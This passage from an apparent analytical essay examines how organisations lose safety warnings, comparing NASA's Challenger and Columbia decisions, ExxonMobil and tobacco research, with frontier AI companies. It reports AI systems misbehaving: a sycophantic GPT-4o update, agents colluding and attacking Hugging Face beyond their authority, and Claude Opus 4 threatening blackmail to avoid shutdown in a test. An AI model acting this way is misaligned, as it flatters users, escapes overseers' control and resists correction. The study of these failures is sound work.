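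This ranking is weak evidence, because Anthropic also recruits people who are worried about AI, and a person there is more likely to have a colleague who signed. The percentages are also rough. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn and found 4% overall, about half of what Wang estimated in October, when the letter had more signatories. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, in which case many other employees may never have received an invitation.

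The wording also made the letter easier to sign. Mowshowitz notes that it asked for preparations instead of an immediate slowdown, used "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and didn't spell out the existential threat. He thinks a demand to be able to "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from a security breach to human extinction.

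Vague wording makes people more willing to sign, but each signature reveals less about the signer's views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signatory from OpenAI opposed stopping at all. An employee who reads the list learns that many colleagues want the option to slow down, but not how many think her company's next model is unsafe, so pluralistic ignorance about that model could persist despite the letter.

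Better data could separate the explanations, although more than one may be true. Each predicts something different about when people signed and what they would have said in anonymous surveys before and after.

| Explanation | When people signed | Answers to anonymous surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Staff were waiting for one another | Slowly at first and then faster, with teammates close together | Own views stay the same, but estimates of colleagues' worry rise |
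| The Hugging Face attack frightened them | Mostly after 21 July, in many unconnected teams at once | Own worry rises after the attack |
| Employers approved | Soon after staff heard that their leaders were in favour | Own worry stays the same, but signing seems safer |

The organisers may already have the signature dates and the invitation list. If most people signed before 21 July, the attack can't be the main cause. Nobody appears to have run the surveys, and it is too late to learn what staff believed before the letter, because people who have just learned that their view is popular tend to misremember how freely they used to express it.

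In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable the average student was. Students generally thought the average student was more comfortable than they were, which could not be true on average. Before its next release, a frontier company could ask the staff who worked on the model whether they think it is ready, and what share of their colleagues would say yes. If 40% privately thought it was not ready and most guessed that only 10% did, the company would have found pluralistic ignorance about a specific danger while it could still delay the release.

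## How organisations lose warnings raised inside them

An employee can recognise a danger, report it and still change nothing, because her managers may misjudge the report or settle the matter without telling anyone more senior. In the best-studied example, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although engineers had argued against it the night before. There is much less evidence that AI companies lose warnings in the same way. OpenAI has described one case in which it overrode its own testers, but in September 2026 it also reportedly shelved a model after internal tests went badly.

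### How the accepted damage grew

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but gas eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this and still seal the joint, so NASA kept flying.

That decision became a precedent. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent about ten years studying the launch decision, later helped investigate the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), whose chapter comparing the two accidents is largely her work, likens NASA's record of past damage to an "elastic waistband". Whenever a shuttle returned safely with worse erosion than before, engineers added the new damage to the range they considered acceptable, so only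 worse damage would alarm anyone the next time.

In a chapter of a history of spaceflight published by NASA, Vaughan (2006) explains why the engineers weren't more worried. After a flight with a lot of erosion, the next flights often had little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. When damage went beyond the accepted range, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

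In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights in Florida. Hot gas burned past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, so the joint had nearly failed. But the second ring was undamaged, the first had eroded no more than rings on some earlier flights, and such cold seemed unlikely to return, so NASA gave low priority to testing O-rings in the cold. A year later, its engineers had too little data to determine whether cold made the joints unsafe.

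Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. It is hard to resist because past success really is some evidence of safety. NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights without losing a crew, which made a very high risk unlikely. But if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

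$$0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$$

A record like NASA's would therefore be unsurprising even if about one flight in 25 ended in disaster. The calculation also assumes that every flight faces the same risk, but none of the 24 had launched in weather as cold as that forecast for *Challenger*.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a teleconference about that forecast. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would take longer to seal. They recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

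Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, disputed their analysis and reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that the remark was out of context. He objected that Thiokol wanted a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successes under the old ones. He also had laboratory tests in which an O-ring worked at 30°F, although not in a real booster joint.

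On the night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, admitted that he had no data to quantify his concern. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night managers asked them to show that it was unsafe. This reversal matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the data imply a 10% chance that a seal will fail. If engineers must show that the risk is below 1%, the shuttle stays on the ground. If they must show that failure is more likely than not, the shuttle flies on the same estimate.

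Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. They voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation against launching. When a NASA manager asked for further comments, nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected later testified that they had been intimidated by management's authority, were used to letting managers decide, and lacked the data to argue further. These reasons were enough to keep them silent, even without fear of reprisal.

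News of the disagreement did not reach the officials who could have stopped the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, a more senior shuttle official, about rough seas that might delay the recovery of the boosters. He did not mention the argument over the O-rings, because he thought it was a problem for his own level and had been resolved there. Early the next morning he told William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it was settled. Lucas was outside the chain of launch decisions and told nobody above him. He later testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

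### Silence without bad faith

The usual explanation for the Challenger launch was that NASA's managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly risked the crew's lives. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's 1996 book, the press and the Rogers Commission had settled on this account. Scholars call such a manager an *amoral calculator*, someone who breaks a safety norm whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

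Vaughan rejected this account. NASA had repeatedly stopped flights, sometimes for months, to fix faults it recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Losing a shuttle would have harmed the agency far more than waiting for warmer weather, so even a selfish manager who took the danger seriously had reason to wait. The decision to launch is easier to understand if the managers believed the risk was small, as years of official reviews had concluded.

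This doesn't excuse the managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that managers in both accidents concentrated on information that supported the result they wanted, which resembles the motivated reasoning that experiments find in people with a stake in a dispute. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that Vaughan emphasised culture too much and power too little, since the engineers had objected and their managers had overruled them. But a manager can overrule someone without lying. If Vaughan is right, laws that punish companies for concealing dangers won't be enough, because managers can pass on false reassurances that they believe.

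Vaughan's second concept, *structural secrecy*, is the way division of labour and hierarchy keep danger signals from the people who decide. *System Effects* contrasts it with deliberate concealment. Everyone at NASA knew about the eroded O-rings, but the officials responsible for oversight did not know how serious the problem was. NASA's launch reviews had four levels, each relying on the analysis of the project group below, and reports became shorter as they went up. If each level had a 70% chance of keeping an important caveat, it would get through all four only 24% of the time.

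The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 shows how a caveat can disappear as information moves up an organisation. Foam from the fuel tank had hit shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. After a large piece struck *Columbia* during launch, engineers asked for satellite images of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", although only the images could show whether one existed. The engineers then presented their damage analysis and described it as incomplete and uncertain. The manager who received it summarised it in a short verbal briefing for more senior managers and left out the uncertainties. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

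The British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that large accidents usually follow "failures of foresight", in which warning signs accumulate for years while people hold mistaken beliefs about the hazard. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966, years after local people had complained about it. Turner noticed that organisations tended to dismiss outsiders' complaints because they assumed they understood the danger better. Vaughan's work helps explain why insiders' warnings can fail too.

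### Do the same mechanisms operate at AI companies?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions behind the *Challenger* disaster are present at frontier AI companies. It compares *Challenger* with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. It draws four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, but its evidence that they operate at AI companies varies greatly from one mechanism to another.

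| Mechanism | Example from an earlier disaster | Claim about AI companies | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | People who urge caution must now prove their case | Strong for commercial competition; analogy for the burden of proof |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight made the next approval easier | Each release without catastrophe weakens the case for stricter standards | Mostly analogy |
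| Structural secrecy | Aldrich never heard about the teleconference | Safety concerns may not reach those who decide on a release | Public statements by former staff |
| Weakened outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies define, run and enforce their own safety tests | Published company policies |

The claim about oversight is the best documented, because companies publish the policies under which they test their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Outsiders often can't tell from public reports whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Barkett and colleagues describe "erosion", but that word fits Boeing better than AI. Boeing's regulator gradually handed over work it had once done itself, whereas outside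 oversight of AI started weak and has recently gained some legal force in California and the European Union.

Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted "in a manner structurally identical" to the shift at NASA. That claim needs evidence about how companies decide on releases. They cite four works on AI races and competition, but three date from 2018 or earlier and could not have described today's release decisions. They also cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack as evidence for false assurance. The report shows that a safety measure failed, but not that earlier successes had made staff careless.

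Their evidence for structural secrecy comes partly from former employees, and they name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. They write that several such accounts describe standards eroding as releases passed without visible harm. Leike and Kokotajlo complained that people working on long-term safety at OpenAI lacked resources and influence. But Leike was an executive there, so its leaders had presumably heard his concerns and chosen other priorities, which would mean his warning was overruled rather than lost. Giving safety staff a direct line to the chief executive would help if the problem were structural secrecy, but it wouldn't have helped Leike much.

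Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a clearer failure of communication in 2024, when she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But she accused Sam Altman of withholding information from the board on several matters, which would be individual secrecy, the explanation Vaughan rejected for NASA. OpenAI's new board chair, Bret Taylor, disputed her criticism and said an outside review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety concerns.

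Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization of deviance but doesn't prove it. They suggest testing this by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. The rules should loosen after competitors make progress if the companies are normalizing deviance, and change after new safety findings if they are learning. The test would need care, because a competitor's release can also reveal something about safety.

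They also concede that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. That could protect them, but the *Columbia* accident suggests that awareness isn't enough. After 1986 NASA set up a new safety office, included engineers at every level of launch review and began recording anomalies to track them. Yet safety offices at its centres still got their money from the programmes they oversaw, and later budget cuts undid other improvements. NASA came to treat foam damage as routine, much as it had O-ring damage.

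The argument doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human extinction. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Google Research, reject that framing of AI risk but also use *Challenger* to criticise the industry. They describe workplaces with constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", and recommend that organisations reward what they call curmudgeons, employees who look relentlessly for faults. Their agreement with Barkett and colleagues adds less support than it seems to, because both papers rely on Vaughan and the same tradition of accident research.

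### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented AI case concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

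OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

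Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared it with the old version among a small group of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than these impressions and released the model. A week later it said this was "the wrong call".

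Like Boisjoly in the *Challenger* teleconference, the testers had noticed something real but could not quantify it, while the case for going ahead was full of numbers. After reading OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then took users' approval as a sign that the training had worked. A flattering model should do well in such a test, so the good result, which helped outweigh the testers' warnings, couldn't show whether the model was helpful or merely flattering.

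Structural secrecy explains part of the failure, because knowledge in one part of the company did not affect decisions in another. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had turned that work into a test that a new version had to pass before release.

Other parts of Vaughan's account fit less well. The people who decided on the release knew about the testers' impressions, and OpenAI doesn't describe accepting steadily more flattery over a series of updates. The testers' warning was also vague. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. A manager who heard that a model felt slightly off could reasonably have wondered how often testers say that about versions that turn out to be fine, a figure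 OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. This would give future testers more influence. OpenAI wrote its account after users had noticed the problem, so it had an incentive to present the failure as an honest mistake. But it volunteered that its testers had raised doubts, which outsiders might never have learned otherwise.

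### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

Researchers study *Challenger* because it exploded. When managers overrule an engineer and nothing goes wrong, nobody appoints a commission to investigate her objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers at each of two companies object to 1,000 releases and are right about 50 of them. Managers at the first company can't tell correct warnings from mistaken ones and heed 10% of each. Managers at the second judge warnings well, heeding 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the mistaken ones.

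| | Poor judges | Good judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings heeded | 5 | 40 |
| Correct warnings overruled, followed by disaster | 45 | 10 |
| Mistaken warnings heeded | 95 | 95 |
| Mistaken warnings overruled | 855 | 855 |

An investigator who looked only at the disasters would find an ignored warning behind every one at both companies. The second company prevents most potential disasters, but the investigator would never see those cases. Most of the warnings that each company overruled were mistaken, so a high rate of overruling doesn't show that managers are reckless.

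A company may be wise to heed warnings even if most of them are wrong. If 5% of objections are correct, a delay costs $10 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, then releasing a model despite an objection has an expected cost of $50 million, five times the cost of delaying it.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. This supports the idea that NASA wasn't unique. But because the review was about applications of the concept, it can't show how common the problem is in organisations generally.

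In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley began to study *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. La Porte's chapter in the same NASA volume lists features they share, including decentralised decisions and an unusual willingness to reward people who find and report errors. In one well-known example, a sailor on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony.

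These organisations show that hierarchy and pressure don't always silence warnings. But researchers chose them for their good records, which biases the sample in the opposite direction from disaster studies. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a history of alarming near misses. An AI company would also find it hard to copy an aircraft carrier, whose crew repeats similar operations thousands of times. Each new frontier model can behave in ways nobody has seen before, so its developers have less experience to draw on when judging which odd results matter.

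High-reliability industries also keep the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He uses the figure only as an analogy, because AI alignment lacks the failure statistics, clearly defined kinds of failure and stable conditions that would make a specific number meaningful. He argues that a safety claim should need stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse.

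Some evidence suggests that AI companies can heed their own tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the company abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. If the report is accurate, a bad result reached people with the power to act, and they gave up a major product launch because of it. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument, in which commercial pressure always defeats caution.

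However, OpenAI made this decision about two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then everyone at the company knew that a model exceeding its authority could cause real damage. NASA also stopped flying when it recognised a fault as serious, but kept flying with damage that seemed minor. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore shows that OpenAI can respond to a strong signal soon after a frightening incident. It is less useful as evidence of how the company would treat a weak signal after a year without trouble, which is when Vaughan's account predicts that warnings will fail.

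Better records could show how often internal warnings prove right. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them up a separate chain that isn't under pressure to release the product. Before a release, a company could also ask each objector what they expect to go wrong and how likely that is, then check the prediction six months later. If impressions like those of the GPT-4o testers came true in one case out of three, managers could weigh that rate against a favourable A/B test.

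## What companies study, publish and disclose

A company with honest and brave staff can still fail to warn of a danger if nobody has done the research that would reveal it. A company can also do the research and keep the result to itself. Outsiders hear nothing in either case, so they find it hard to tell these failures apart.

Frontier companies publish little research on some important dangers, and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have complained about control over what they may publish. But the companies also publish damaging findings about their own models, and in 2026 they themselves announced several break-ins by their agents.

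### Research that nobody does

Sociologists use the term *undone science* for research that outsiders would find useful but that those with the money or access do not carry out. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes it as work that funders neglect although social movements or other civil society groups consider it worth doing. Governments and companies decide which research gets money, so scientists tend to study what interests those funders, and other research can go undone without anyone suppressing it. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency. Critics sometimes get their research done because funders disagree with one another and some studies cost little, though the scientists who do it may lose standing.

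One of their examples is a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region. Regulators in the United States and Canada restricted a chlorine compound only after research had shown that it was harmful. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises both governments, argued that this approach could never work because industry was producing too many chlorine compounds and by-products to test them all. They wanted governments to presume the whole class dangerous. An industry group answered that scientists can judge a product only by its own physical and chemical properties.

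The main weakness of the concept of undone science is that people can disagree, as the two sides did, about which research is missing. Someone could call any study that nobody has run undone science, even if it isn't worth running. To apply the concept to AI companies, there must be reason to think that a missing study would matter and that the companies have an incentive to avoid it. One useful sign, mentioned in the symposium *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, is that the gap often coexists with a much larger body of industry-funded research that supports the product's safety.

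### What ExxonMobil knew

ExxonMobil researched climate change and understood the findings. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 of the company's documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and paid, editorial-style advertisements in *The New York Times*. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt.

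Climate science was less certain in 1980 than in 2000, so Supran and Oreskes accepted doubt about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about whether humans were the cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. One of them classified all the documents. To check the result, both independently classified a random sample of 36 and agreed on 89% of the overall positions.

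ExxonMobil denies suppressing climate research and points to its scientists' publications. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, also objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertisements and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that at most 4% of the advertisements took a position on human-caused warming. They then examined 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. They also pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for a critical review that Swarup cited. Supran and Oreskes aren't neutral either, since both have supported fossil fuel divestment campaigns and given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can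 read the documents and check how they classified them.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of 16 temperature projections in 12 documents written by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that the scientists had built or run themselves, often with outside researchers. Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched the warming that followed. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government studies.

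The company's scientists had therefore recognised the danger, told their managers and even published in journals, but the company failed to communicate the danger to the general public. A frontier company could do something similar by describing a fault on page 150 of a technical report and calling the model its safest yet in the announcement. Researchers could apply Supran and Oreskes's method to frontier companies' reports and advertising now, but they could not compare these with internal documents until a court released them or someone leaked them.

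### What the tobacco companies paid for

The tobacco companies also publicly denied what they knew internally, and used research grants to help them do it, as *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) recounts. In 1952, *Reader's Digest* told a mass audience about studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies accepted the conclusion internally, but in 1954 they ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. In it, they promised to put people's health above every other business consideration and to cooperate with those who protected it.

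Tobacco companies set up a body to fund independent research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this work was good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects were often lawyers, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported, which the industry used as proof of its social responsibility.

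This was a deliberate case of undone science, and the public learned the motive behind the grants only in 1998, when litigation exposed internal documents. But if a company never runs a study, there is no memo about the result for a court to find. The famous cases therefore probably overstate how common suppression is relative to undone science. Company lawyers may also have learned from them that an unfavourable result in the files is more dangerous than no result.

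### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla examined whether technology companies had a similar hold on AI research. They listed all 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searched their CVs and websites for money from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI. In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award to the professor. "Any tie" also includes company money during graduate study and any past job or internship at one of the companies.

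Many professors published too little information for Abdalla and Abdalla to classify them, and the percentages the paper emphasises exclude these professors. The ranges in the table show what the percentages would be if none or all of them had company money.

| Faculty | Direct funding, where known | Possible range | Any tie, where known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 29–73% | 84% | 47–91% |
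| Working on AI | 58% | 36–74% | 88% | 56–93% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 58% | 39–71% | 97% | 65–98% |

Even the lowest figures are substantial. But professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the study offers little evidence that companies target potential critics with grants. It also covers only four elite universities, and an internship fifteen years ago is a weak reason to distrust a professor.

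Abdalla and Abdalla's study didn't test whether funded professors reach different conclusions. They state that they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, but argue that influence doesn't require it, because grant applicants adjust their questions to suit the funder. This is plausible, and a company scientist interviewed by Field and colleagues similarly claimed that academics avoid talking about extreme AI risk for fear of losing funding. A stronger test would compare what professors publish before and after a grant.

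Readers often can't see researchers' ties to companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses an article in which 17 researchers urged governments to demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Five of them had links to technology companies that the article did not list. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The researchers may have been sincere, but a legislator would want to know about those links. Casper and colleagues also object to the advice itself. If companies control much of the evidence, waiting for it before regulating gives them a reason not to produce it. They recommend starting with rules that make companies look for risks and document them.

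### Where the tobacco comparison fails

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the comparison with tobacco partly because it provokes disgust. Colleagues had insisted during drafting that peer review protects computer science from bias, and the two wanted readers who believe this to consider whether they would accept the same answer from a cancer researcher funded by tobacco companies. They also acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it's easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy.

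The comparison with the tobacco industry is weakest on what companies tell the public. Tobacco company presidents denied in 1954 that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. If the AI companies are running a campaign of doubt, it must be about particular products or harms rather than the danger of AI in general. Any internal documents that would show such a campaign are not public.

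Independent research may be harder on AI than on tobacco. A doctor could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but academics depend on AI companies for access. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that academics must therefore accept a conflict of interest to do critical work.

### Gaps in the companies' published research

The companies' papers show which dangers they study in public. Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of eleven research areas. The table combines some of the smaller areas.

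| Research area | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpreting what happens inside models | 24% |
| Reliable behaviour in unusual situations | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty, unlearning, and safety by design | 13% |
| Deliberately building deceptive models to test safety methods | 1% |
| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0% |
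| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company gains from each area of research. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so a company has a commercial reason to pay for it. The researchers expected companies to remain less interested in deceptive test models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs).

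Two years later, interactions between AI systems caused the best-known AI accident so far. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). More research on such interactions might not have prevented the attack. Companies may have studied the problem after July 2024 or without publishing, and a paper about it wouldn't necessarily have changed how OpenAI set up its tests.

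Research on deceptive models has not developed as incentives alone would suggest. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which one team deliberately trained a model with a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. In June it published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models from several companies in a fictional office. In 96% of trials of one version of the scenario, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Talk of danger may help Anthropic's reputation, but here the company was reporting on a product it was selling, and others could test the claim.

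In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in research on what happens after chatbots are released, when people ask them about health, money or relationships. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

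Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on high-risk subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with them. Commercial incentives can't explain most of this neglect, because university researchers don't sell chatbots and neglected these subjects almost as much. Strauss and colleagues also attribute it to companies not sharing records of how people use their products, which leaves university researchers with little to study.

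The breakdown by subject is better evidence of commercial influence. Overall, universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper. On misinformation the ratio was nearly seven to one (53 papers to 8), but on factual errors and faulty code, which make a product worse for paying customers, it was only 28 to 24. The companies published six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour in more than five years, and neither group published any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

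These counts are rough. The team searched titles and abstracts for fixed words, so it would miss a paper on "emotional reliance" that never used the word "addictive". It also excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, which contain many of their safety tests. The team counted 16% of the companies' generative AI papers as being about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', so the companies don't avoid safety research as a whole, though they may avoid some parts of it.

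People see different gaps in companies' research depending on which dangers they fear. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies neglect research on large-scale accidents and misuse. Strauss and colleagues think that worry about human extinction has already drawn too much attention away from ordinary harms. Both could be right, since companies might neglect unprofitable research of either kind.

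### Control over what staff publish

Companies' published papers include only the research that managers approved for release. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that, according to seven current and former researchers, Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use and results that made Google's Gemini models look bad compared with rivals. It had also reportedly blocked a paper on security weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might seem like retaliation against OpenAI.

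A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses, and said it gives the affected company time to fix them before publication. Google DeepMind said its new policies would preserve its teams' ability to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The drop fits the researchers' account, but it could also reflect the company's shift from pure research to building Gemini.

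In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left in September, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that OpenAI should build solutions and not just publish research on hard subjects. He argued that the company was responsible for outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economists did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits.

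The two articles relied largely on unnamed or departing staff, who may be unusually dissatisfied, and neither shows that a company hid evidence of a dangerous model. But both articles suggest that managers consider a result's effect on the company before releasing it. Google had faced this complaint before. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects.

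Companies also have good reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues note that the same research can make a model both safer and more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor or a hostile government. Some results stay private because nobody wanted to spend a month writing them up. None of these reasons would prevent a company from telling a regulator what it had found. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors publish a summary, while directors and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report.

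After an embarrassing failure, a company may say as little as possible. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published a report on its cause. The failure was public, but without such a report other developers could not learn how to avoid the same mistake.

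### Why silence can be profitable

In theory, suspicious customers can force a company to reveal bad results. Suppose a test gives each model a safety score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and anyone can verify a score once the company publishes it. If customers know that the company has a score, a company with 0.6 will publish to avoid being mistaken for one with a lower score. Silence then suggests a score below 0.6, so a company with 0.5 publishes too, and so on until only a company with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described this logic in separate papers in 1981.

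Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the logic breaks down if the company might not have run the test. Let $p$ be the chance that it did. The company will hide any score below $t$, where $t$ is the average score that customers expect from a silent company:

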